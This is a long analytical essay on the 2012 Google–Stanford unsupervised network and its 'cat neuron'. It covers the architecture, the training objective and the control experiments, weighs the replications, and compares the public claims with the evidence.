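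When all 25 filters are identical, pooling can only make the output tolerant of shifts. If they differ, one may fit an edge at 40° and its neighbor an edge at 50°, so the pooled value stays high as the edge turns. Le, Ngiam and colleagues had argued for not sharing weights for this reason in 2010. The network then has to learn which filters to place next to each other, but it can also learn to tolerate changes of angle or size without having that tolerance built in.

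The third sublayer performs local contrast normalization. It first subtracts a weighted average of the neighboring outputs from each pooled value, and then divides by the typical size of the differences nearby:

g = p − average of p in the neighborhood

y = g / max(0.01, √(average of g² in the neighborhood))

Suppose a unit's pooled value is 3, its neighborhood averages 1 and the typical difference there is 0.5. Then g = 2 and y = 4. If the image had twice the contrast, these three values would double to 6, 2 and 1, but y would still be 4. The output therefore measures how much a unit stands out from its neighbors, and it can be negative. The floor of 0.01 prevents division by values near zero in blank regions.

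The output of one stage is the input to the next. Le and colleagues compare this alternation of selective and tolerant layers to older models inspired by the visual cortex, such as the Neocognitron.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) chose the network's sizes mainly to fit their computing budget. In the appendix, they varied the filter width from 12 to 20 and the number of maps from 6 to 10, and found that accuracy on faces changed only slightly.

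### The training objective

Training adjusts the encoding weights W₁, which hold the filters, and the decoding weights W₂. The pooling weights H stay fixed and uniform. For a stage with inputs x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵐ⁾ and k pooling units, the program minimizes

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here W₁ᵀx is the list of filter outputs. The formula squares each output, and Hⱼ adds up the squares in pool j. The group set λ to 0.1. The small constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero.

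The first term measures how badly the stage reconstructs its input from the filter outputs. Without it, training could minimize the second term by setting every filter to zero. The idea comes from *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, in which Le, Karpenko and colleagues modified independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for finding sparse features. Standard ICA prevents useless or duplicate filters by requiring all filters to be orthogonal, which is impossible when there are more filters than input values. A reconstruction penalty works with any number of filters. They proved that their method is equivalent to a sparse autoencoder with linear units, no biases and the same sparsity penalty.

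The second term is approximately the sum of all the pooled values, and it favors sparsity. If the squares of all the filter outputs add up to 25, the penalty is √25 = 5 when they all fall in a single pool, but 25 when they are spread evenly over 25 pools.

The same term also determines which filters end up in the same pool. If two filters respond to an image with 3 and 4, they add √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the term when they share a pool, but 3 + 4 = 7 when they are in separate pools. Minimizing the term therefore favors pooling filters that tend to be active for the same images. In practice these are mostly filters for similar patterns, so a pool can come to tolerate small changes in a pattern without any label showing that the two versions belong together.

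In the 2011 method the decoder used the same weights as the encoder, but in 2012 the group let them differ, because this made the work easier to distribute and gave better features. Under the new objective as printed, dividing W₁ by ten and multiplying W₂ by ten cuts the sparsity penalty to about a tenth without changing the reconstruction. Le and colleagues do not explain what prevented training from lowering the penalty this way. The 2011 method limited the size of the filters, and the larger network may have had a similar limit.

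The three stages were trained jointly on the sum of their objectives. The first stage reconstructs the raw pixels of each frame, and the second and third each reconstruct the output of the stage below. Dean's 2025 talk describes the goal as reconstructing raw pixels, which strictly applies only to the first stage. None of the objectives is specific to faces or cats, and a face neuron is useful for training only if it helps describe its stage's input with few active pools.

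### A billion weights on a thousand machines

The paper gives the network's size as 1 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the other large networks it cites but a millionth of the size of the human visual cortex. Nearly all of these parameters exist because the network doesn't share weights across positions. If filters sit at every possible position and the sublayers don't pad their inputs, the three stages have roughly 268,000, 200,000 and 142,000 filter units and a total of 1.14 billion encoding weights, close to the 1.15 billion in Le's slides. With one shared filter per map, the network would need only about 49,000 encoding weights.

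By the same arithmetic, the top layer has about 125,000 neurons, and each covers about a sixth of the image, in a window roughly 80 pixels across. The face neuron therefore responds to only one part of the image, and each of the famous 2012 pictures represents one neuron at one location.

No single machine could hold the model, so the group spread each copy over 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. Local windows made this possible, because a machine responsible for the left side of the image rarely needs anything from a machine responsible for the right side. The group ran five copies at once, each on its own fifth of the data. For every batch of 100 images, the procedure was:

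1. A copy fetches the current weights from a set of central parameter servers.
2. It computes the gradient on its batch.
3. It sends the gradient back, and the servers apply it immediately.

The copies did not wait for one another, so by the time a gradient arrived, other copies had usually changed the weights used to compute it. Dean called this "completely mathematically wrong" but said it worked. Not waiting also made training faster. Le explains in his doctoral thesis, *Scalable feature learning* (2013), that if the servers had to collect every gradient before each update, one slow machine would hold up the rest, and with a thousand machines there is nearly always a slow one.

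According to the paper, training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. Le's slides give one week, and one set of slides lists 2,000 machines. These figures may come from a later run. An earlier version of the paper gives the same figures for a network that the group fine-tuned with labels to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. That network reached 15.8% accuracy on about 20,000 categories.

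### How the group found the face neuron

After training, the network had no neuron marked "face". To find one, the group needed labels. It assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The other 23,974 were random pictures from ImageNet. The group resized each image to fill the window of a top-layer neuron, then did the following for every neuron:

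1. Record the neuron's output for all the test images.
2. Place 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest output.
3. For each threshold, classify every image above it as a face and every image below it as something else, and count how many answers are right.
4. Keep the best of the 20 accuracies as the neuron's score.

The highest-scoring neuron for faces reached 81.7%. Always answering "no" would be right 64.8% of the time, the share of images without faces. The best neuron in an untrained copy of the network scored 67.0%. When the group retrained the network without the frames in which a detector had found faces, the best score was 72.5%.

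The group chose the neuron and threshold using the same images on which it reported the accuracy, so luck raised the score a little. With 37,000 images, chance shifts an accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and the best of 2.5 million combinations of neuron and threshold might gain about one point by luck, which is too little to explain a 17-point lead over always answering "no".

Readers can't tell how unusual the neuron was, because Le and colleagues published the score of one selected neuron out of perhaps 125,000 and don't report how many others came close. Lee and colleagues had instead published averages over all the features in a layer.

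The neuron misclassified about 6,800 images, roughly half as many as always answering "no" would. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these errors were missed faces and how many were false alarms. If the neuron detected 70% of the faces, for example, it must also have exceeded its threshold for about 12% of the other images. That would be respectable in a test where a third of the images are faces. But if only 3% of the images were faces, as in the patches from the training frames, about 85% of the images above the threshold would show something else. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more faces.

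Le and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the neuron's outputs for faces and for other pictures. The outputs tended to be above 0 for faces and below 0 for the other pictures. Even the best threshold misclassified nearly one image in five, so the neuron responded to faces with a clear tendency but was far from a grandmother neuron.

### Cats and bodies

The group repeated the procedure with two more test sets, one for cat faces and one for human bodies, keeping the proportion of positive images almost the same. The cat faces came from a dataset for cat detection, and the other images in that set came from ImageNet. For human bodies, the positive and negative images all came from a pedestrian detection benchmark.

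| Test | Positive images | Other images | Always "no" | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 13,026 | 23,974 | 64.8% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 13,026 | 23,974 | 64.8% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 10,000 | 18,409 | 64.8% | 74.8% |

These accuracies come from the paper's text. One part of its results table agrees with them, but another part lists 76.8% for bodies and 74.6% for cats. For cats, the difference is about 57 of the 28,409 images, too few to matter.

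The cat neuron, which became the most famous of the three, had the lowest accuracy, at 74.8%. It misclassified about 7,200 images, compared with 10,000 for always answering "no". A neuron that exceeded its threshold for half of the cat faces and about one in nine of the other pictures would have about the same accuracy.

In the face and cat tests, the target images came from one collection and the other pictures from another. Photographers and curators frame their subjects in characteristic ways, so a neuron could score above 64.8% on faces partly by responding to a large centered subject or a plain background, and the cat result has the same problem. The body test mostly avoids it because both kinds of image came from the same benchmark. The 76.7% for bodies is therefore the cleanest of the three results, although it applies specifically to pedestrians in black-and-white pictures, and Dean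 remembered a neuron for "the backs of pedestrians".

The group chose the three concepts in advance and then searched for neurons that matched them, so the search gave little information about what the rest of the top layer had learned. Le's slides show the best stimuli for 13 more features, identified only by number and without accuracies.

### The pictures of a face and a cat

Le and colleagues used two methods to check whether the best neuron's preferred image was really a face. They first ranked the test images by the neuron's output and displayed the top 48. They argued that this reliably finds near-optimal images because the test set is large, but warned that it may fit noise. With tens of thousands of images, some will score highly by accident.

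The ranking can also include only images that the researchers put in the test set. For example, the body neuron's top images are all black and white because the pedestrian benchmark is. More than a third of the images in each test set were positive, so even a neuron with random responses would have had many faces or cats near the top of its list.

The second method was activation maximization. The group searched for

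x* = arg max f(x; W, H) subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1

where f is the neuron's output and the weights W and H stay fixed. The paper actually prints "arg min", although its text describes an image that maximizes the output. This must be a slip, probably because optimization software usually minimizes, so that one maximizes f by minimizing −f. Taken literally, the printed formula would find the image that suppresses the neuron most.

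The group cited Berkes and Wiskott and the Montreal report for this method. Its version added a line search, which tries different step sizes before each move. The search produced a blurry but recognizable human face for the face neuron and a blurry cat face for the cat neuron. It constructed the well-known "cat neuron" picture from the network's weights, so the picture is neither a video frame nor an average of cat photographs.

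Le and colleagues acknowledged that such a search can get stuck in a local optimum. They did not report what image it started from, how many starts they tried or whether different starts led to the same picture. These details would have been useful because the Montreal searches no longer all produced the same image at only 20 × 20 pixels, and a neuron's window in this network is about four times as wide.

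Even so, the synthesized face is good evidence that the network's weights encode the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. The search had no access to the test images and no built-in preference for natural-looking pictures, so the arrangement had to come from the weights unless the starting image already contained it. The face also eases the worry about framing, because a neuron that responded only to plain backgrounds is unlikely to have produced one.

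The choice of norm probably mattered less than in the 2009 Montreal work. The 2012 network has no biases or sigmoids, and its normalization cancels contrast, so doubling every pixel value leaves the output unchanged as long as the divisor stays above 0.01. But an image with a norm of 1 is very faint, so the 0.01 floor may have had some effect.

Because of the normalization, the neuron's output is its pooled response relative to that of its neighbors. The search can raise this output by strengthening the neuron's own pattern or by weakening its neighbors' patterns, so the optimal face may exaggerate whatever distinguishes this neuron from those nearby.

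### Shifting, scaling and turning a face

Le and colleagues used photographs to find out which changes the face neuron tolerates, whereas the Stanford group had analyzed the response around the optimum in 2010.

The researchers took 10 face images and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to 20 pixels, then scaled them to between 0.4 and 1.6 times their original size. For rotation, they used 10 sequences from the Sheffield Face Database, each showing a different person turning their head by up to 90°. In each test, they averaged the face neuron's response over the set of images and plotted it against the size of the change. They concluded that the neuron was robust to shifts, scaling and rotation in depth.

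The architecture has built-in tolerance to some shifts but not to scaling or rotation, which makes those two the more interesting cases. The three pooling layers, each five positions wide, can together absorb movement over a range of about 12 pixels, so a response that held up at 20 pixels would also depend on the learned weights.

The evidence is thin, though. It consists of curves averaged over 10 images or 10 people, with no numerical score or measure of how much individual faces differed. The 2012 tests also omit the unit's firing rate on random images, which Goodfellow and colleagues, including Le and Ng, had used as a baseline three years earlier. A curve that stays high could therefore mean that the neuron still detects the face, or it could partly reflect the neuron's response to many other things of similar size. The group also didn't test an untrained network on the same transformations.

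All of these tests used the face neuron, but the paper concludes that the face, body and cat neurons are all invariant to scale and rotation. The published evidence for the cat neuron consists of its accuracy, the distribution of its outputs, its top test images and the synthesized picture. None of these shows how the neuron responds when the same cat moves closer or turns its head.

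## Control experiments and replications: how much training and scale contributed

Compared with always answering "no", the best face neuron in the 2012 network made 48% fewer errors and the best cat neuron 28% fewer. Some of that lead could come from easy test images, from the network's architecture, or from searching so many neurons that one was bound to do well. Le and colleagues ran controls for most of these possibilities, more thoroughly for faces than for cats. The best accuracies they found were:

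| | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Same network, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| K-means, 30,000 centroids | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
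| Full network without contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Full network, detected faces removed from training | 72.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

### Random weights and simple templates

The network with random weights has the same windows, pooling and normalization as the trained one, and the group searched it for its best neuron in the same way. Training contributed 14.7 of the 16.9 points by which the face neuron beats always answering "no", and 8.8 of the 10 points by which the cat neuron does, so the architecture and the search can explain little of the result.

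Researchers still disagree about how selective units in untrained networks are. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports face-selective units in untrained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute such claims. They looked for units that responded more strongly to one category than to every other in one set of pictures, then checked those units on a second set. They found selective units in all 36 trained networks, but no units in the 20 untrained networks met their strict threshold. With a looser threshold, they found some units in untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently carry over to the second set.

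The 67.0% accuracy for random weights is compatible with either view, because a unit can respond slightly more to faces on average, and so pass a statistical test for selectivity, while classifying images hardly better than a rule that ignores the images.

The linear filters are a tougher comparison. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches from the training images, each the size of a test image, and measured the cosine similarity between each patch and every test image. They then treated the similarities as a neuron's outputs and picked the best of 20 thresholds. Since nearly 3% of the patches in their earlier check contained a face, a few thousand of these filters were probably pictures of faces. The best filter probably was too, although they don't show it.

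A single template of this kind scored 74.0% on faces, achieving more than half of the trained neuron's lead over always answering "no", so the face test was fairly easy. On cats, the best template scored only 67.8% (the paper's text gives 67.2%), perhaps because cats' heads vary more in pose and markings. The cat neuron looks better than its low accuracy suggests, because it beat the best template by 7.0 points, nearly as much as the face neuron's 7.7.

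The best first-layer neuron scored 71.0% on faces and 67.1% on cats, so a single local feature such as an edge or a patch of color isn't enough to match the top layer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because a first-layer neuron covers a window only about a third as wide as a top-layer neuron's. The group resized the test images to fill the larger window, so a first-layer neuron could respond to an eye or the edge of a cheek but never to a whole face.

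### Other methods on the same machines

Le and colleagues also trained ordinary deep autoencoders and K-means clustering on 1,000 machines for three days, tuning both within the limits of their computing resources. Neither method had a unit that matched the best linear filter on faces, though both came within a percentage point of it on cats. The six-layer autoencoder did slightly worse than the three-layer one on faces and bodies and slightly better on cats, so extra layers alone did not help much.

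These results count against the simplest explanation of the 2012 network's success, that with a thousand machines any method would have found a face neuron. They are less conclusive about which part of the method mattered. The autoencoders used sigmoids, and the paper's short description of them mentions neither pooling nor contrast normalization. K-means used images shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels to save computation. According to an earlier version of the paper, the group tried these methods while developing its own algorithm, and researchers usually put more effort into the method they publish than into the alternatives.

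Removing contrast normalization and retraining is a cleaner test because it changes only one component. The best face neuron lost 3.2 points. The best cat neuron lost over 5 points, which left it only 1.5 points ahead of the best linear filter. Most of the cat neuron's advantage over a linear filter therefore depended on a hand-designed step with no learned weights. The experiment can't show whether normalization improved the training of the higher layers or made the finished network's outputs easier to separate with one threshold.

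Le and colleagues report one number for each setting, with no measure of spread across repeated training runs. A gap of 15 points is large enough to trust without that measure, but the differences of a point or two between the baselines are harder to interpret.

### Training without faces

In the strongest control, the group retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector had found a face. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell by 9.2 points, to slightly below that of the best linear filter.

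This control helps with a problem the others leave open, which is that the faces and the other test images came from different collections with different framing. A network trained on YouTube without faces had the same architecture and went through the same search, and it could still learn about centered subjects and plain backgrounds. If such cues explained the 81.7% accuracy, removing the faces should have made little difference. Instead, it eliminated well over half of the 14.7 points that training had added.

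The remaining 5.5 points may come from framing cues, other features that happen to suit faces, or faces the detector missed. Automatic detectors of that period often missed faces that were in profile or partly hidden, so the filtered set probably still contained some. A stricter filter might have lowered the score further.

However, removing a frame with a face also removes the hair, shoulders and background. It also shrinks the training set, and Le and colleagues do not report by how much, or whether removing the same number of random frames would have hurt performance. The drop is therefore good evidence that the face neuron depended on pictures of people, but slightly weaker evidence that it depended on the faces themselves.

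Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, later filtered out faces more carefully. A face detector first screened the 1.28 million training photographs of a 1,000-category version of ImageNet. Two people then removed any image that either of them thought showed a human or primate face, including cartoons and artwork. The team also dropped categories with too few images left, which reduced the set to 662,619 images in 736 categories. They then trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on these labeled images.

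Two channels (groups of units that share a filter) in the last convolutional layer still responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. But they were much less selective than the face-selective channels in a normally trained AlexNet, responding on average 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the normal network. Five more networks trained without faces also developed one or two weakly selective channels each.

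So a network trained only on other objects can develop a mild preference for faces, and training on faces makes it much stronger. This fits the 2012 results, in which the network trained without the detected faces scored between the untrained network and the fully trained one. The comparison is loose, because AlexNet was trained with labels and the 2012 network was not. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026) reports that the more upright faces a face-recognition network was trained on, the more strongly it showed effects known from people, such as doing worse on upside-down faces.

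Xu and colleagues also found that the face channels of the normal network responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, while those of the face-deprived network did not. Le and colleagues could have tested their neuron on inverted faces with almost no extra work. Inverting a face keeps its colors, framing and individual features but changes how the features are arranged.

The paper reports no training run without cats, although a method for detecting cat heads had been published in 2008, in the paper from which the group took its cat pictures. The evidence that the cat neuron depended on cats in the training data is therefore indirect. It consists of the gap between the trained and untrained networks, the lead over the templates, and the synthesized picture of a cat's face. The picture is the best evidence of the three, since it is hard to see how a network trained without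 cats would produce the ears. But it shows the preferred image of one selected neuron and does not measure how much the score depended on cats.

### Picking the winner on the test images

Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, so the score is partly due to luck. They could have avoided this by choosing them on half of the 37,000 images and testing on the other half.

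The baselines had the same chance to benefit from a lucky choice of neuron and threshold. The untrained network had exactly as many neurons and thresholds to choose from, and there were 100,000 linear filters, close to the roughly 125,000 neurons in the top layer. If luck had produced the 81.7%, it should have raised the baselines' scores too.

Luck also barely raises the score of a neuron whose output is unrelated to faces. Only about 35% of the images above any threshold will be faces, so answering "face" for them is wrong more often than right. The best threshold is therefore one that almost no image exceeds, and even the best such neuron scores hardly better than always answering "no". Luck slightly raises the score of a neuron that does separate faces from other images, but not enough to change the comparison with the baselines.

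The search needed labels, but they contributed too little information to the detector to undermine the claim that the network learned without them. Picking one of 125,000 neurons and one of 20 thresholds takes about 21 bits, far too few to describe a face. Whatever the neuron encodes about eyes and noses must have come from the unlabeled frames.

These replies do not resolve the problem of the two collections. Splitting the test set would not have helped, because a held-out half of the same images would have had the same quirks. Dipani and Ratan Murty's second set of pictures is a better check because it came from a different source. The 2012 control without faces partly addresses the problem for the face neuron, but there is no equivalent control for the cat neuron.

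### When faces are rare

Accuracy also depends on how common faces are in the test. Suppose a hypothetical neuron catches 75% of the faces and wrongly exceeds its threshold for 15% of the other images. On the 2012 test set, where 35.2% of the images are faces, its accuracy would be

0.352 × 0.75 + 0.648 × 0.85 ≈ 0.815

or 81.5%, almost the same as the real neuron's. Now take 10,000 images of which 3% show a face:

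| | Above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 300 images with a face | 225 | 75 |
| 9,700 images without | 1,455 | 8,245 |

Only 225 of the 1,680 images above the threshold, about 13%, are faces. The accuracy is now 84.7%, lower than the 97% from always answering "no".

The published accuracy is consistent with a wide range of other combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. A neuron with 81.7% accuracy could detect anywhere from 48% of the faces, with no false alarms, to all of them, with false alarms for 28% of the other pictures. For the cat neuron, the range is from 28% of the cats, with no false alarms, to all of them, with false alarms for 39% of the other pictures. The distributions that Le and colleagues plotted overlap, so both neurons probably lie somewhere between these extremes.

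For this reason, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recommend reporting both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). They also use informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for a rule that always answers "no" and 1 for a perfect detector, and it doesn't depend on how many faces the test set contains. The hypothetical neuron's informedness is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 on both sets of images.

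Gale and colleagues applied several measures to AlexNet and found that its most selective units had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. The same units had looked much better on other popular measures. One of these counts how many of the 60 images that activate a unit most belong to the same class. A unit can get a perfect score while missing nearly all the other members of the class. Likewise, the 48 top-ranked faces that Le and colleagues displayed don't show how many other faces their neuron missed.

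The 2012 experiment tested whether a network could learn anything about faces from unlabeled images. A test set with many faces is fine for that question, so none of this makes the result wrong. But the 81.7% figure doesn't measure how reliably the network would detect faces in ordinary pictures.

### The ImageNet result

The abstract of the 2012 paper also reports a 70% relative improvement in recognizing ImageNet's 22,000 categories. This result and the cat neuron came from separate training runs on different data, though people often mention them together.

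For ImageNet, the group first trained a network without labels on both YouTube frames and ImageNet's own images. It then put one classifier per category on top, trained the classifiers with labels, and finally adjusted the whole network with labels. For comparison, it trained the same architecture from random weights using only the labeled images. The results were:

| | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
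|---|---|---|
| Earlier best | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| New network without pretraining | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| New network with pretraining | 19.2% | 15.8% |

On 22,000 categories, the pretrained network beat the earlier best accuracy by 6.5 points. The same network without pretraining beat it by 4.3 points, so about two thirds of the gain did not come from learning from unlabeled images. On 10,000 categories, however, the network without pretraining was slightly worse than the earlier best, and only the pretrained network beat it.

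Pretraining raised accuracy by a similar proportion both times, 19% relative to its previous value on the smaller set of categories and 16% on the larger one. The earlier records used for comparison differed more. They came from different methods, and the record on 22,000 categories may have been easier to beat. Without pretraining, the new network's accuracy was about a sixth lower on 22,000 categories than on 10,000. If the method behind the 16.7% record had lost the same proportion, it would have reached about 14.1% on the larger set, and 15.8% would be an improvement of about 12% instead of 70%. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so the 14.1% is only a rough guess.

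*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues) presents the ImageNet gain as a benefit of training very large networks. The run without pretraining is consistent with that, but the 2012 paper doesn't include a smaller version of the network on the same task, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

The ImageNet classifiers used the whole top layer, so their scores are not evidence about single neurons. The pretraining images were also ImageNet pictures, which people had collected to illustrate categories, rather than random video frames.

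A much smaller network soon did well on ImageNet when trained with labels. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, on 1.3 million labeled images. It picked the right category for 60.3% of the test images, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 15.8% because it is for 1,000 categories.

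### A replication by clustering

Two further studies from Stanford found face-selective units in networks trained on unlabeled YouTube images. Neither was independent of the original, since Ng co-wrote both and Le helped with the second.

*Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Karpathy and Ng, 2012) used clustering instead of an autoencoder. The team downloaded 1.4 million video thumbnails, converted them to greyscale, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels at random positions and scales. Most patches showed clutter or a fragment of an object. The team estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of the patches, or 57,000, contained a well-framed face.

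The system learned in four steps:

1. A variant of K-means learned 6,400 small filters from pieces of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. A second clustering algorithm collected similar filters into 128 groups. A group's output is the strongest response among its filters, so it stays high when the pattern changes slightly.
3. The program divided each 32 × 32 patch into 16 pieces and computed the 128 group outputs for each piece, giving 2,048 numbers per patch. K-means then learned 150,000 new features from these numbers.
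4. The program grouped similar features again, to get units that tolerate larger changes.

The team then used labeled images to search for face-selective features, as Le and colleagues had done, but scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve. The numbers below therefore can't be compared with the 81.7% accuracy.

| | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best feature learned directly from 32 × 32 pixels | 64% |
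| Linear classifier trained with face labels | 77% |
| Best grouped feature (step 4) | 80% |
| Best second-layer feature (step 3) | 86% |

The most impressive comparison is with the linear classifier, which was trained on half of the labeled images and still did worse than a feature learned without labels. However, the team used labels to pick that feature from 150,000, only a handful of which were good face detectors.

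The one-step clustering behind the 64% in the first row may also explain why K-means did so poorly as a baseline in the Google–Stanford paper, which apparently clustered whole small images in a single step too. Even the 64% came from a special training set with more faces than usual. On the full set, the one-step version learned only edges and arcs and scored about 45%. Clustering succeeded with an intermediate layer that tolerates small changes. The layers and the pooling seem to have mattered more than the choice between clustering and an autoencoder.

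Coates, Karpathy and Ng used 30 machines with 240 processor cores for three days, compared with 16,000 cores at Google. A fair conclusion is that a face unit doesn't require a billion parameters or the 2012 network's training objective. Their own conclusion, that "almost any highly scalable implementation of existing feature-learning concepts" would be enough to discover such features, goes too far, because Le and colleagues' autoencoder and K-means baselines ran on 1,000 machines and did not discover them.

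People usually point a camera at their subject, so a network that receives whole video frames gets many objects near the center. This system was trained on random patches instead, in which faces were almost never well framed, and it still learned to detect them.

The team reported no score for cats and described discovering more kinds of object as an unsolved problem of scale. Its results therefore support the face neuron finding but add no evidence for or against the cat neuron.

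### A larger network that did worse

In the second study, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues copied the 2012 architecture much more closely, using ordinary servers with graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. They could train a network with 1 billion parameters on 3 machines in a couple of days, and one with 11 billion on 16 machines in about three days. Google's equipment had cost around $1 million and theirs around $20,000, according to The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear*, which credits Wired for the figures.

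The training set was 10 million YouTube thumbnails, cropped to 200 × 200 pixels. The team trained the network's three stages one after another instead of jointly. It also required every filter to have a norm of 1 and used the same weights for encoding and decoding. These two constraints prevent training from lowering the sparsity penalty just by rescaling the weights, which the 2012 objective apparently allowed. Face units still appeared, so this rescaling can't be what produced them.

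The test used 13,152 faces and 48,000 other images, which the team reweighted so that the accuracies would be comparable with those of Le and colleagues:

| Best unit for | 2012 network | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Always answering "no" would score 64.7% here, and the best unit in a network with random weights reached 64.8%. Picking the best of a great many random units therefore gained only 0.1 percentage points, which confirms that selection alone produces very little on this kind of test.

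The face result therefore held up well. The best unit in the 1.8-billion-parameter network made 67% fewer errors than always answering "no", compared with 48% fewer in 2012. The reason for the improvement is unclear, but it may be the use of thumbnails instead of random frames as training data, since uploaders often choose a thumbnail that shows the subject clearly. The cat result was slightly weaker than the original, with 24% fewer errors than always answering "no", compared with 28%. The effect is still real, at 8 points above the random network, but cats remained the hardest of the three categories.

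The larger network did worse on all three. For cats, it removed only 13% of the errors, about half as many as the smaller network did. Coates, Huval and colleagues called this surprising. Adding nonlinearities and tuning the settings improved the results slightly. The researchers suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

The two networks differed in more than size. In the second and third stages, the larger network had filters 32 positions wide instead of 20, so its top units covered more of the image. It also had six times as many weights to learn from the same 10 million thumbnails, and training made only about two passes through the thumbnails for each of the upper stages. The comparison shows that enlarging the network this way didn't help, but a larger training set might have changed that.

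The training objective may also be a reason. It favors describing images with few active pools and doesn't depend on whether any one unit responds to all cats. A network with more units can use separate ones for different poses or breeds, and the best single unit would then respond to fewer cats even if the layer as a whole represented them better. Consistent with this, when the team tuned all the stages jointly, the network met its training objective better, but its best units were no more selective.

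Le and colleagues had suspected that earlier networks were too small, but their paper doesn't test this directly by running the same method on fewer frames or with far fewer weights. The clustering study found face features with a small fraction of the computing power, though it still used tens of millions of patches and 150,000 features. Some minimum of data and features is probably necessary, if only because a rare object has to appear often enough for a unit to come to represent it. Above that minimum, the only direct comparison was between networks with 1.8 and 11.2 billion parameters, and the larger one did worse.

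## What was claimed in public, what critics objected and how the claims fared

Most people first heard of the 2012 network from the news, just before the group presented it at a conference in Edinburgh. On 25 June, Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?*, wrote in The New York Times that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats". The next day, Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post on Google's blog, compared it to a very small "newborn brain" that spends a week watching YouTube. They wrote that nobody had told the network what a cat was and that it had "discovered" what one looked like by itself. Dean went further in the Times, saying that it "basically invented the concept of a cat".

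The paper gives cats much less space. Its title doesn't mention them, and in the abstract Le and colleagues write only that the network is "sensitive to" concepts such as cat faces. But they also used looser language before journalists did. Later in the paper, they write that their pictures confirm that the face neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces", and they say much the same about cats and bodies.

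Dean and Ng's own claims were also more cautious than the headlines. They put "newborn brain" and "discovered" in quotation marks and called the comparison informal. Ng told Markoff that likening the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". He said it would be fantastic if existing algorithms only needed to be run at a larger scale, but he suspected that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

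Five claims circulated that summer. From the weakest to the strongest, they were:

1. One neuron responds more strongly to cat faces than to other pictures.
2. The network has a concept of a cat.
3. The result supports the idea of grandmother neurons.
4. A baby could learn to recognize faces in the same way.
5. More computing power will be enough to get from here to human-like perception.

### A cat detector and a concept of cats

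There is good evidence that one neuron responds more to cat faces. The neuron clearly outperformed an untrained copy of the network and the best simple template, as did a unit in the 2013 replication. A training run without cats and a second set of test pictures from another source would have strengthened the case.

Some early readers doubted even this. In a Hacker News thread of 22 June 2012, programmers and a few machine learning researchers argued about the paper before newspapers covered it. One commenter called the detectors "overfitted junk", because the group had trained a huge number of them and kept the few that did well on the test images. The suspicion was reasonable, but the paper's control with random weights resolves it. Another commenter, who admired the work, warned against reading the accuracy of about 80% like a written exam score, because always answering "no" would already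 do well.

The longest useful exchange in the thread was about labels. One commenter objected that the detector was not fully unsupervised, because the group could find its best neuron only by testing all of them on labeled pictures. Another replied that a network could learn from a billion unlabeled images and then need only about a thousand labeled faces, which would cut the human work by a factor of a million. Both were right, because the detector formed without labels but nobody could have identified or used it without them, a step that Dean left out when he used the word "invented".

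Whether the network had a concept of a cat depends on what "concept" means. In the paper's results tables, the word is the heading for faces, bodies and cats. In that sense, saying that the network learned a concept means little more than that it contains a neuron that separates one kind of picture from the rest. Most people mean more by the word. Someone who has the concept of a cat knows that a cat seen from behind is the same kind of animal as one whose face appears in a photograph, and that it is alive and might scratch.

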